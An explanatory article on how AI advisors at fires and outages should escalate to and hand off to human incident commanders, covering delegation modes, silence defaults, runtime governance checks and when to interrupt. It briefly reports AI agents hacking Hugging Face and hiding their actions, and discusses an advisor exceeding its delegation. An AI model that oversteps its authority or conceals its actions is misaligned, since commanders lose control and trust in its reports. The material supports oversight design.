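# How AI advisors should escalate and hand off to human incident commanders

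## The incident commander's job and where an AI advisor fits

An incident commander has overall authority at a given moment over the response to an emergency, such as a factory fire, a crash with dozens of injured people, or a software fault that takes down a large online service. Commanders set objectives, divide the work among other people, and decide what happens next while reports keep arriving. They seldom fight the fire or repair the server themselves. An AI advisor monitors the same incident and informs the commander or recommends an action. It may also run a few tasks that people have delegated to it. Even a correct warning from the advisor can be useless if it reaches someone too busy to hear it or if nobody knows who should decide how to respond.

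### One person in charge

American emergency services organise command under the Incident Command System, which began with wildfires. In 13 days of 1970, fires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, a timeline from the joint programme that designed the system, says the agencies cooperated as best they could, but poor communication and coordination hampered them. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists faults from that period: too many people reported to one supervisor, radios were incompatible, agencies used different terms, lines of authority were unclear and, probably worst, so were the objectives. Congress funded research in 1971. The agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and began limited field tests, and by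 1981 crews were increasingly using the system on emergencies other than fires. Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* records that the system became the model for the National Incident Management System, the present US framework.

The remedy was mostly to settle who reports to whom. *NIMS Management Characteristic*, a course text from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), sets out the principles. Under unity of command, each person reports to only one supervisor, and those reporting lines form a chain of command that ends at the commander. Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one supervisor. FEMA suggests five as a guideline, because a supervisor's attention is limited. An AI advisor that reports directly to the commander also takes up some of that attention, even if it isn't on the organisation chart.

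Below the commander, an operations chief directs the crews, a planning chief gathers and processes information, and others handle logistics and finance. Separate officers handle the press, partner agencies and safety. Much of an AI advisor's work resembles that of the planning section's situation unit, which collects and maps what responders know about the incident. The safety officer is a different sort of precedent, because that officer has authority to stop unsafe acts as well as point them out.

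More than one person may fill the incident commander's role. When several agencies or jurisdictions share an incident, they may form a unified command, in which their representatives act as commander together and each agency keeps its own authority. Command can also pass from one person to another as an incident grows or lasts a long time.

Software companies adopted the scheme for computer outages. Google's *Managing Incidents*, a chapter from the company's book on running large services, keeps roles for command, operations, communication and planning, and adds two rules that matter for any automated helper. The commander holds every role not delegated to someone else, and only the operations team may change the system during an incident. The chapter shows why with a fictional outage. The person in charge does not know that an engineer named Malcolm is involved, and Malcolm deploys a change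 he is sure will help. The remaining servers restart and crash. Google calls this freelancing. An AI agent with access to the same controls could do the same thing faster, with no colleague in the room to notice.

### What a commander can take in

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *FireOPS* (Wallner, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) uses researcher Mica Endsley's three stages: perception, comprehension and projection. A commander may see that smoke has begun to lean (perception) but not realise that the wind has turned (comprehension), or realise it but fail to anticipate the danger to the crew downwind (projection).

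Experienced commanders move through these stages very fast. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers, with 23 years' experience on average, and identified 156 decision points in their accounts of difficult incidents. The officers made 78% of these decisions in under a minute. In over 80% of cases they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what that type calls for, without considering an alternative. They compared options in fewer than 12%, and many did not feel they had decided anything.

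These officers rarely decided by comparing options, so a fact that breaks the pattern may be worth much more to them than a ranked list. One crew leader in the study sprayed what looked like the seat of a house fire and saw that the water had too little effect. The house was also growing very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. At a chemical plant, another commander correctly cooled the storage tanks with water before smothering the fire with foam, but he later learned that runoff had seeped into a neighbouring building's basement and created a new hazard. A sensor in either basement could have alerted the commander to a danger he had no means of seeing.

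The study is good evidence that deciding by recognition is common, but much weaker evidence that it is best, because the researchers studied how officers decided rather than whether they decided well. The officers were also reconstructing their thoughts from memory, and the researchers had no formal check on whether two coders would classify a decision the same way.

A commander in the middle of such work may not hear an alarm. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* reports a 2016 simulation in which people guided aircraft while listening for warning tones. They missed 2% of the tones when they only had to listen, 28.76% when the guiding was easy, and 46.21% when it was hard. Adding aircraft to guide made a significant difference, but adding aircraft to watch in the background did not. The experiment was small and involved no fire commanders, but *Improving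 auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, a 2025 paper, cites similar findings from real flights. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* points out that in hospitals, noise can also mask an alarm, and a nearby emergency can occupy everyone who would have answered it.

The other difficulty is the volume of information. During one outage of Google's cloud service, which lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes, 41 people wrote 26,000 words in the chat channel, according to Google's *Incident Response*. Reading them all at an ordinary pace would take more than an hour and a half. The hospital leaders in *Rural hospital incident command leaders’ perceptions of disaster preparedness* described both information overload and a lack of reliable information. *Group processes and interoperability*, a study of Britain's response to Covid-19,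 cites research that haste, bad information, uncertainty and fear of blame can together lead to "decision inertia", in which a commander swings between the possible harms of acting and of not acting. According to the interviews in *Prehospital major incident management*, medical commanders at the scene of major incidents adapt by keeping their messages short, and they mostly decide alone.

### Time limits, people and models

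If time pressure harms human judgment more than a machine's, a commander has a reason to rely more on the machine when time is short. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 residents (doctors in specialist training) in obstetrics and gynaecology and eight language models on the same 60 multiple-choice clinical cases, 40 without a time limit and 20 with one. The residents' accuracy fell from 73.2% without a limit to 49.6% with one. The models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance (P = .075).

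The residents' score fell partly because the timed questions were harder. Correcting for difficulty raises their timed score to 56.5%, still far below their untimed score. The correction multiplies the score by 1.139, which is also the ratio of the models' untimed score to their timed score. This effectively assumes that time pressure did not affect the models and that harder questions caused their entire decline. That is plausible for software, but the experiment cannot confirm it because the timed and untimed cases differed.

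The gap between a medical exam and a fire is even larger, since nobody in the study had to monitor a radio or account for a crew. All the residents came from one Italian school, and the models date from 2024, well behind those of late 2026. Over the whole test, fifth-year residents scored 87.1%, about level with the three best models at 88.3%, while first-year residents scored 44.7%. A fire chief with 20 years of service may therefore have less to gain from an advisor than the average resident's score suggests. Still, the study shows that a time limit can make trained people considerably less accurate, and that one should not assume it reduces an AI advisor's accuracy by the same amount.

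People under pressure can err by following an AI when it is wrong (overreliance) or ignoring it when it is right (underreliance). Telling commanders to trust the advisor more will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, unless it also helps them tell good advice from bad. Agreement between commander and advisor is a poor guide to whether the advice is good, because both may be making the same mistake. Martinelli and colleagues found that the best models and the residents tended to go wrong on the same questions (a correlation of 0.67). Underreliance often comes from experience with false alarms. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes this "cry-wolf effect" in pilots, who come to mistrust true alarms after hearing many false ones. Experiments that give people AI advice under time pressure test both errors more directly than an exam can.

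### AI at the incident in 2026

The FireOPS platform is an example of what AI does in a command post today. Volunteer firefighters in the Austrian district of Perg built it, and 132 brigades had installed it by May 2026. It gives commanders a live map of incidents, vehicles, hydrants and weather. Its AI component is an assistant that searches about 27,000 fire-service documents, such as operating manuals and hazardous-materials sheets, and uses a language model to answer questions from them. During a flood in September 2024, before the assistant existed, crews looked up this kind of information in paper manuals or asked for it over the radio. The assistant is still in pre-production, and Wallner and colleagues, who are among its developers, have not yet measured how often it retrieves the wrong passage or invents an answer. They report that the shared map, which needs no language model, helped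 commanders most during the flood.

Emergency calls in the district still go to a human dispatcher, who identifies the responsible brigade and triggers the alarm, which FireOPS then picks up. In outage response, Google was using bots a decade ago to log incident traffic and post alerts to the responders' chat channel, though this is closer to record-keeping than advice. Opinion in the fire service favours modest uses. *AI is an assistant, not an automator* (2026), from the trade news site FireRescue1, reports that Dan Chuparkoff challenged fire leaders to give AI the routine work and leave judgment, accountability and decisions to humans. In *Connected but not coordinated*, Schaeffer (2026), a fire chief, writes that connectivity has never been better and that the problem now is filtering noise and setting priorities.

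An assistant that answers questions from manuals responds only when asked. Harder problems arise when a system monitors the incident on its own, interrupts the commander unprompted and can operate equipment.

### The warehouse fire

An invented example has all of these features. A warehouse containing solvents is burning, and one crew is working on its eastern side. An AI advisor reads the sensors, radio traffic and weather data. It also runs the pumps that keep contaminated water out of a nearby river, a task people have delegated to it. At 14:00, it estimates a 30% chance that a wind shift will carry toxic smoke over the crew at 14:25.

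The advisor informs the commander when it puts the forecast on the commander's map, where nobody has to respond to it. It escalates when it interrupts the commander because someone has to decide whether the eastern crew stays. Escalating means bringing a matter to a person with more authority because it needs that person's attention or decision. The decision is the commander's both before and after the interruption. Handing off transfers responsibility from one party to another. If the advisor can no longer run the pumps safely and a pump operator takes them over, responsibility stays with the advisor until the operator accepts it.

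Anyone who confuses these acts can easily lose track of a crew or a river. The log will show a forecast as delivered even if nobody looked at the screen it appeared on. Perg's firefighters had a milder form of this problem in the 2024 flood, when alarms went out but commanders had to telephone station chiefs or wait for radio check-ins to estimate how many people were coming. The developers later added a button that lets each responder answer "coming" or "not coming".

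A worse mistake is possible with the pumps. Suppose the advisor reports a pump fault to the commander, and its software treats the report as a handoff and stops controlling the pumps. The commander, busy with the eastern crew, takes the report as a warning and assumes the advisor is still in control. Neither of them is now running the pumps, and the water is rising towards the river.

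## Settling in advance who decides what

Before any fire starts, planners can prevent a mix-up like the one over the warehouse pumps by writing a delegation, which is a recorded grant of authority to decide or act within stated limits. A delegation for the pumps could let the advisor set pump speed between 40% and 90% of maximum, as long as the level gauge in the holding basin is working. The advisor would log each change and show it to the pump operator. The operations chief would grant this authority when the incident begins, and it would expire after four hours unless the chief renewed it. The chief or the commander could withdraw it at any moment, by voice or with a switch on the pumps. If the advisor reported a fault, it would stay responsible for the pumps until the operator accepted them.

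The speed limits protect the pumps, which can burn out if they run dry. The gauge condition ends the advisor's authority once the advisor can no longer measure the effect of its changes. The permission has an expiry time because fires change, and a busy commander may forget to cancel a permission that made sense at 14:00.

### Sorting the actions

Permission to "manage the water" would be too broad because it would cover both the pumps and the outfall, a gate that releases water from the basin into the river. An operator can correct a wrong pump speed in seconds, but nobody can get solvent back out of a river. Planners therefore have to consider each action separately, asking whether people could undo it, how much harm it would do if it were wrong, and how long they would have to decide.

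A person can reverse an action only if they notice it in time, so an unreported change may be hard to undo even when the equipment makes reversal easy. Harm can come from failing to take a needed action as well as from taking a mistaken one. Planners also need to compare the time available for a decision with the time people take to answer. If a commander usually needs four minutes to reply during drills, a question with a two-minute deadline will probably expire before they answer, so it only informs them of the decision.

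Planners can then assign each action to one of four modes.

| Mode | What the advisor does | If nobody answers | In the warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act and report | Acts at once, then tells a named person | The action stands | Changing pump speed within the limits |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces the action, waits a set time, then acts | The action goes ahead | Diverting water into a sunken loading dock |
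| Propose and wait | Recommends the action and waits for approval | The action does not happen; the advisor asks the next person | Opening the river outfall |
| Inform only | Supplies facts, forecasts or advice; people decide and act | The advisor may escalate | Forecasting smoke over the eastern crew |

Small, reversible actions suit "act and report". An action that is both irreversible and seriously harmful when wrong belongs under "propose and wait", however little time there is. "Inform only" describes who acts, not how urgent the information is. For example, the smoke forecast may justify interrupting the commander at once, although the advisor has no power to move the crew.

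Act unless vetoed is the mode that planners are most likely to misuse. People can object only if they hear the announcement, and busy people often miss alarms, so the mode is less of a compromise than it looks. A sensible test is whether the action would still be acceptable if nobody heard the advisor announce it. Opening the outfall fails this test, but flooding the loading dock passes because crews can pump the water out and the damage is mostly to stock.

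Even actions that look harmless can interfere with other people's work, as Malcolm's did in Google's fictional outage. An advisor that speeds up every pump, keeping each within its limits, could overload the generator that also powers the command post. The delegation should therefore also cap the combined load and name who is told about each change.

### Where the modes come from

The modes condense a scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. They were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, whose operators could not steer every movement because signals travel slowly through water. The scale lists ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, from the person doing everything up to execution to the computer doing the whole job and deciding whether to tell anyone.

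Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. Levels 1 to 4 (inform only) range from no help, through a full set of options and a shortlist, to a single suggestion. At level 5 (propose and wait), the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 (act unless vetoed), it gives the person limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 (act and report), it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, at level 9 only if it chooses to, and at level 10 it ignores the person altogether. An incident commander should rule out levels 8 to 10, because nobody can take responsibility for a response while parts of it go unreported.

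The 2000 paper also separated four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. The warehouse advisor can collect and analyse wind data with no human help and still play no part in deciding where the crew stands. An advisor therefore has no single level of autonomy, and a plan that gives it one has probably not considered the four kinds of work separately. Parasuraman and colleagues would choose each level by looking first at its effect on the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors.

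Those effects can begin well before a machine acts on its own. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military command, Annett and Giordano (2026) set out a five-level scale with the human role and the main risk at each level. At the second level, the AI only ranks options and models outcomes, but they argue that its framing shapes what the person sees before deliberation starts. When the machine carries out constrained tasks under supervision, they expect people to drift into passive monitoring, and they call for fixed points at which a person must intervene or review. The essay is opinion and offers no measurements, but its point about framing applies to propose and wait, because a commander who approves the outfall has decided only the question as the advisor framed it.

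### When nobody answers

Every action that needs a reply also needs a default on silence, which is what the advisor does if nobody answers within a set time. Planners can find that time by working backwards from the harm. Suppose that at 14:05 the basin has room for another 350 cubic metres and is filling at 10 cubic metres a minute, so it will overflow at 14:40. A person needs about three minutes to understand the question and decide, and the outfall then takes five minutes to open far enough to help. A warning must therefore arrive by 14:32, the latest useful time. If the advisor asks the commander at 14:20 and the deputy at 14:26, allowing each six minutes to reply, it can still ask a third person at 14:32.

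The next person on that list must have the authority to decide. If only the commander or deputy may approve a release into the river, a radio operator who answers instantly can't help. Under a unified command, the plan should also name the agency that decides about the outfall. Asking everyone at once would be faster, but two people might give different answers.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) describes a draft protocol with a common format for the messages that people and AI agents exchange while sharing work, and an append-only log of those messages. An optional feature called "whisper" lets an agent ask a person a narrow question in the middle of a task, with a fixed set of possible answers, a deadline and a default that applies if the person doesn't answer in time. For the outfall, the answers might be "open", "keep closed" and "ask my deputy",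 with a deadline of 14:26 and a default of keeping the gate closed and asking the deputy.

An "Ask my deputy" button is worth including because silence is ambiguous. The commander may not have received the question, may be thinking about it, or may have decided to leave it to someone else. Shahid and colleagues require software to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout or a failure. A commander who presses the button at 14:21 gives the deputy five extra minutes.

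The protocol is at version 0.2, and its specification illustrates whisper with matters such as whether to refund or replace an order. The specification leaves thresholds to whoever deploys the protocol, and acknowledges that the protocol can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it. The network is also quite likely to fail in a burning building. If it splits, a separate coordinating server can accept messages on each side, so the commander could refuse to open the outfall while the deputy, cut off from the commander, approves it. CHAP would detect the conflict after the connection returned, but people would have to resolve it, and by then the gate might have been open for ten minutes. For an irreversible action, the plan should name one server that can release approval, and treat losing contact with it as a refusal.

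Waiting can also cause harm. If the outfall stays closed and nobody answers, the basin will overflow at 14:40 and the water will run uncontrolled across the yard and into the river anyway. Planners who foresee this can authorise a less harmful action beforehand, which in the warehouse is diverting water to the loading dock. The advisor announces at 14:26 that it will do this at 14:32 unless someone objects. The diversion gives it more time to keep trying to reach a person about the outfall.

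### Making the limits hold

A written limit is of little use if the advisor's software can exceed it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which a separate component checks an agent's plans and actions before they take effect. One "plane" makes the decision, and the other four enforce it through the network, identity systems, devices and data. Ordinary permission software can only allow or deny a request. Tallam adds six other outcomes: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. If the warehouse advisor requested 95% pump speed, the checker could modify the request to 90%. If it requested opening the outfall, the checker could escalate the decision to a person, so escalation would no longer depend only on the advisor's judgment.

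The design also keeps authority from growing as one agent passes work to another. If C₁ is the set of actions that the first party in a chain may take, C₂ the set that it grants to the next, and so on, the authority of the last party is

A = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ,

the actions that appear in every set, leaving out any permission that has expired. Suppose the operations chief may control pumps and outfall, and grants the advisor pump speed alone. A helper program that the advisor starts can then change pump speed at most, whatever the advisor tells it to do. In tests of the core software this rule held in every trial, and each check took a few millionths of a second, which is nothing beside the minutes a commander may need. Tallam has yet to test the whole system with a working agent.

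The architecture "fails closed", so an action does not go ahead unless every relevant check succeeds. That is right for the outfall, but in an emergency it could be disastrous for the pumps, because a fire that cut the cable to the checker would also block every pump command while the basin filled. The planners have to decide separately what the pumps do when the check itself fails. Holding the last approved speed may be enough if that is a safe state, meaning that people can leave the pumps running that way for a known time without serious harm.

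### When a person and a machine give opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation (2004) reconstructed the last minute. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance device that warns crews of nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. The devices coordinate so that if one tells its crew to climb, the other tells its crew to descend.

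A single controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and the visual conflict alert on his radar display, and controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't get through to him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS signaled a climb, and the Boeing's signaled a descent. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but another crew member answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,890 feet.

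The controller didn't know what either device had told its crew to do. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the impact, but he did not take it in. The investigators found that the Tupolev's crew had acted against their TCAS, but they also blamed international regulations and the instructions from airlines and the manufacturer, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew had to decide whether to follow the controller or TCAS, a question that others should have settled years earlier. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional one.

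In October 2002, before publishing its final report, the bureau recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS order to climb or descend even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

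TCAS takes priority over the controller because two devices have already agreed on complementary moves, only seconds remain, and the controller can't see what they agreed. Those conditions are narrow and don't justify ranking machines above people in general. In the warehouse, the commander may know that a firefighter is standing in the loading dock, which no sensor shows. The plan can therefore rank the commander's order above the advisor's action in every case, and require anyone who gets contradictory instructions about the pumps to follow the human one and report the conflict. Under both rules, everyone knows the ranking beforehand, including the party whose order is overridden.

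### Acting when no person can answer

The hardest disagreement is over emergencies in which nobody with authority can reply in time. Some people hold that an AI system that needs approval must keep waiting for it even then. Others would let the system take limited emergency action.

One reason never to let the consent requirement lapse is that the advisor would gain authority just when its judgment deserves least trust. Commanders stop answering because radios fail, smoke fills the command post or several crises arrive together, and the same events damage sensors and create conditions that the AI's developers never tested. The advisor would also be judging for itself whether there is an emergency and whether anyone can be reached. A faulty message queue could then lead it to open the outfall while the commander stood fifty metres away, and an attacker could get the same result by jamming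 the radio. Afterwards, nobody could name the person who had decided. Annett and Giordano regard passive oversight and diffuse responsibility as the most dangerous conditions.

AI companies have recent reasons to worry about systems that put the task first. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, pointed to a July 2026 incident as a "warning shot". Roughly 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published that September, would require its models never to resist correction or shutdown. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), the draft also says that a model must fail its task if success would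 meaningfully violate the code. Autonomous work must have an agreed stopping condition, and a model needs fresh authorisation to continue beyond it.

Those who would permit emergency action reply that waiting is also a choice and can kill people. Doctors treat an unconscious patient without asking because most patients would want them to. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, perhaps after passing out. Requiring the system to obtain consent first would defeat its purpose. On this view, consent still holds in an emergency because people gave it earlier, when they had time to think, and limited it to particular actions and conditions. Annett and Giordano, despite their concern about human judgment, would also allow more autonomy in time-sensitive operations "with safeguards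 in place", but they do not specify the safeguards.

Much of the dispute disappears once planners distinguish actions authorised beforehand from those the advisor improvises. The draft code, as Hennis describes it, seems to allow for the loading dock case, because the organisation deploying a model can set policies for it within the code's limits. It would not let the advisor invent a reason to open the outfall. The remaining dispute is over who or what decides that the conditions for a pre-authorised action have been met. The F-16 system compares the aircraft's path with a terrain map, and engineers can test that comparison thousands of times. A language model's conclusion that "the situation now justifies a release" is much harder to test. The case for emergency action is strong when a simple measurement triggers it, such as the basin reaching a marked level, and a person can still stop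 or undo the result, but it weakens if the advisor must also interpret the rule.

Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on the draft in September. It was not yet using the draft to train models, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. In the order of authority that Hennis sets out, the code comes first, the deploying organisation's policies second and the user's preferences third. An incident commander typing at a screen could count as a user, in which case a setting chosen by the software team might outrank an order given at the scene unless the fire service writes the commander's authority into its policies. Text from tools and files carries no authority by default, which matters for an advisor that reads radio transcripts. The words "open the outfall" in a transcript might come from a commander giving an order or from a firefighter asking a question, so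 the plan needs a separate way for the commander to confirm orders.

Some emergencies will still fall outside every plan. Suppose the loading dock is already full at 14:32, nobody answers, and the advisor calculates that opening the outfall would do less damage than letting the basin overflow. The advisor may be right, but under the delegation it must leave the gate closed, keep calling and record that it could not protect the river. If it were allowed to open the gate whenever it calculated that this would do less damage, its power would have no real limit, and the commander could not know beforehand when it would act. Supporters of emergency action would still say that a bad rule had caused the extra damage. The planners can add a tested exception for a full dock before the next fire.

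## Deciding when to interrupt the commander

The warehouse delegation specifies what the advisor may do with the pumps and the outfall, but not when it should interrupt the commander with news the commander has not asked for, such as the smoke forecast. Planners can cover some cases with triggers, which are conditions written in advance that require the advisor to escalate whenever they hold. Forecasts are harder because the harm may never come, while the interruption disrupts the commander's work either way. For these, the advisor needs a rule that weighs the chance of harm against that disruption, and it has to know how late a warning can arrive and still be useful.

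### Triggers

Six kinds of trigger cover most of what a commander needs to hear about.

| Trigger | What it detects | In the warehouse fire |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to life | Someone may be hurt before anyone else notices | A firefighter's motion sensor shows no movement for 30 seconds |
| Irreversible step | Someone is about to do a thing that nobody can take back | A request to open the river outfall |
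| Edge of delegated authority | A task will soon need more than the advisor may do | The pumps run at 88% of maximum, the limit is 90%, and the basin is still filling |
| Conflicting evidence | Two sources cannot both be right | The basin gauge is steady but a camera shows the water rising |
| Worsening trend | A measurement is heading for a limit it has not yet reached | The solvent store warms by four degrees a minute |
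| No progress | Work has not had the expected effect after a set time | Ten minutes of water have not cooled the eastern wall |

Planners can easily forget the last of these because no event triggers it. Yet in the study by Klein and colleagues, the crew leader ordered everyone out of the burning house partly because the water was having little effect.

One team at Google includes a time limit like this in its conditions for declaring an incident, which brings in a commander and assigned roles. The team declares one if fixing the fault needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if an hour's concentrated analysis has not solved it. An engineer can check all three without estimating how bad the fault will become, and the hour limit catches faults whose seriousness nobody has recognised. The team would rather declare early and close the incident after a simple fix than set up the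 whole structure hours into a growing problem. In the well-run version of Google's fictional outage, the engineer on call asks a colleague to take command when the second of five data centres fails, before any user is affected.

These are one team's rules of thumb, and an hour would be far too long at a fire, where planners might allow ten minutes. Declaring early is also easier to justify before a commander is at work. Once a commander is managing the emergency, every extra alert diverts their attention from it.

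*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI agent escalate to a human under any of three conditions: a rule flatly prohibits the action, the action is irreversible, or the agent is truly unsure whether its rules permit it. If the agent can fix the problem by changing its plan, it does so without involving a human. In a test on a supermarket supply chain, a purchasing agent about to place a $45,000 order, above a $10,000 limit, stopped and asked a manager. Another agent, about to contact a supplier missing from the approved list, switched to an approved one without asking anybody.

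All three conditions concern what the agent is about to do, so none would be triggered by the smoke, which is coming whatever the advisor does. Bandara and colleagues tested only four scenarios, which they designed themselves. They also acknowledge that a language model may judge the same case differently between runs. That is a good reason to use ordinary code for the measurable triggers, such as the pump limit and the ten-minute clock, and to use the language model for those that need interpretation, such as whether two radio reports contradict each other.

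### Weighing the warning against the interruption

Let p be the chance of a harmful event, B the loss that a warning can avert, and c the cost of interrupting the commander. If the advisor stays silent, it gives up an expected saving of p × B. If it speaks, it costs the commander c whether or not the event happens. The advisor should therefore interrupt when

p × B > c, which is the same as p > c / B.

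Horvitz's 1999 Microsoft Research paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, covers the more general case of a software assistant that must guess what its user wants. If, compared with holding back, acting on a wrong guess loses F and acting on a right one gains G, the assistant should act when the chance that its guess is right exceeds F / (F + G). For an interruption, F is c and G is B − c, so the threshold is again c / B. Horvitz also let the assistant ask the user, in which case it does nothing at low probabilities, asks at middling ones and acts at high ones. He illustrated the principles with LookOut, an assistant that decided when to help schedule meetings from email.

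The smoke forecast has a similar middle range, where the advisor should interrupt the commander but not recommend withdrawal. Suppose the planners put the harm of smoke reaching the eastern crew at 100 points and the harm of an interruption at 5. Then the advisor should interrupt when the probability of smoke reaching the crew is above 5%. Withdrawing the crew also does harm, because the fire will spread while nobody is fighting it on that side. If the planners put that harm at 40 points, the advisor should recommend withdrawal only when the probability is above 40%. At 14:00 the forecast is 30%, so the expected harm from smoke is 30 points, which is six times the harm of an interruption but less than the harm of withdrawing. The advisor should give the commander early notice of the forecast and the time by which a decision is due, without recommending withdrawal.

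Only the ratios between the point values matter. An advisor that interrupts when the probability of harm reaches 5% is treating the harm as 20 times as bad as the interruption, even if nobody has assigned points to either. The decision to give notice is fairly robust, since a 30% forecast would justify it even if an interruption counted for 25 points. The recommendation to withdraw is more sensitive to the point values, since a 50% forecast does not justify it if withdrawal should count for 55 points.

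The calculation overstates the value of the early notice. It treats the full 100-point loss as avoidable, which assumes that the commander will act on the smoke, but by the advisor's own figures a 30% chance is too low to justify a withdrawal. The notice is worth sending only if it could change what someone does, and it could, because the commander may know things the advisor does not. If the crew has nearly finished, for example, leaving might lose only 20 points, and a 30% chance would be enough to justify it. The commander can also have the crew clear its way out, which sacrifices little and shortens any later withdrawal.

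B shrinks if someone else will probably raise the alarm. If there is an even chance that the safety officer will see the wind turn in time, a warning from the advisor averts only 50 points on average, and the threshold doubles to 10%. c should include the harm that false alarms do to the commander's trust in later warnings. How well the threshold works depends on how well the advisor can estimate p.

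### Counting back from the harm

Planners can find the latest useful time for the smoke warning by counting back from the harm, as they did for the outfall. The smoke may arrive at 14:25, so the latest useful time is 15 minutes earlier, at 14:10. The commander needs 3 minutes to understand and decide, the order takes 1 minute to reach the crew, the crew needs 8 minutes to get clear, and the planners allow a margin of 3 minutes.

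14:25 − (3 + 1 + 8 + 3) minutes = 14:10

At 14:08 new wind readings raise the estimate to 50%. The expected loss is now 50 points, compared with 40 for withdrawing, so the advisor interrupts again and recommends withdrawal, with two minutes to spare.

The durations should come from the slower drills. If a planner uses the average decision time, the commander will miss the schedule about half the time unless the margin covers the delay. The time of harm is also uncertain. If the wind could shift at any time from 14:20 to 14:30, a cautious planner counts back from 14:20 and gets 14:05. The recommendation at 14:08 would then use up the entire margin.

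Suppose instead that the estimate rises only to 38% by 14:10. The advisor has no grounds to recommend withdrawal, but it should tell the commander that any later start would cut into the margin. The commander may value the crew's safety more highly than the planners did, and should know that waiting is also a decision. Until 14:13 the crew can still get clear by using up the margin. After that, a full withdrawal can't finish before 14:25, so the advisor has to recommend what is still possible, such as breathing apparatus or a shorter move upwind.

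Early preparation changes these times. If the crew clears its route after the 14:00 notice and can then leave in 5 minutes, the latest useful time becomes 14:13. The commander gains three minutes to watch the wind, which may be the best reason to give notice.

### Two warnings in the cockpit

Airliners already carry a two-step warning system of this kind, TCAS, the device whose instructions conflicted with the controller's over Überlingen. It has been in wide use since the mid-1990s. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes the first step as a traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", and the second as a resolution advisory. After a traffic advisory, pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare, but they must not manoeuvre because of it, and they do not report it to the controller. A resolution advisory is an instruction that takes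 priority over the controller's, and pilots should begin to follow it within five seconds.

TCAS times both warnings by the seconds left until the aircraft are closest. The nominal thresholds rise with altitude.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 ft above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 ft above ground to about 5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s |
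| About 5,000 to 10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above about 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s |

In its simplest form, the time is the distance between the aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two aircraft at the same height, seven nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, have 42 seconds left. Above 20,000 feet, their crews will already have received the traffic advisory and will be seconds away from the resolution advisory. When TCAS works out which way to send the aircraft, it allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, just as the latest useful time allows for the commander's delay.

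If an aircraft turns or climbs suddenly, a resolution advisory can arrive with no traffic advisory before it. The fire advisor should also be able to skip the early notice. If the smoke forecast jumped from 4% to 60% at 14:07, an early notice would waste time, and the advisor should recommend withdrawal immediately.

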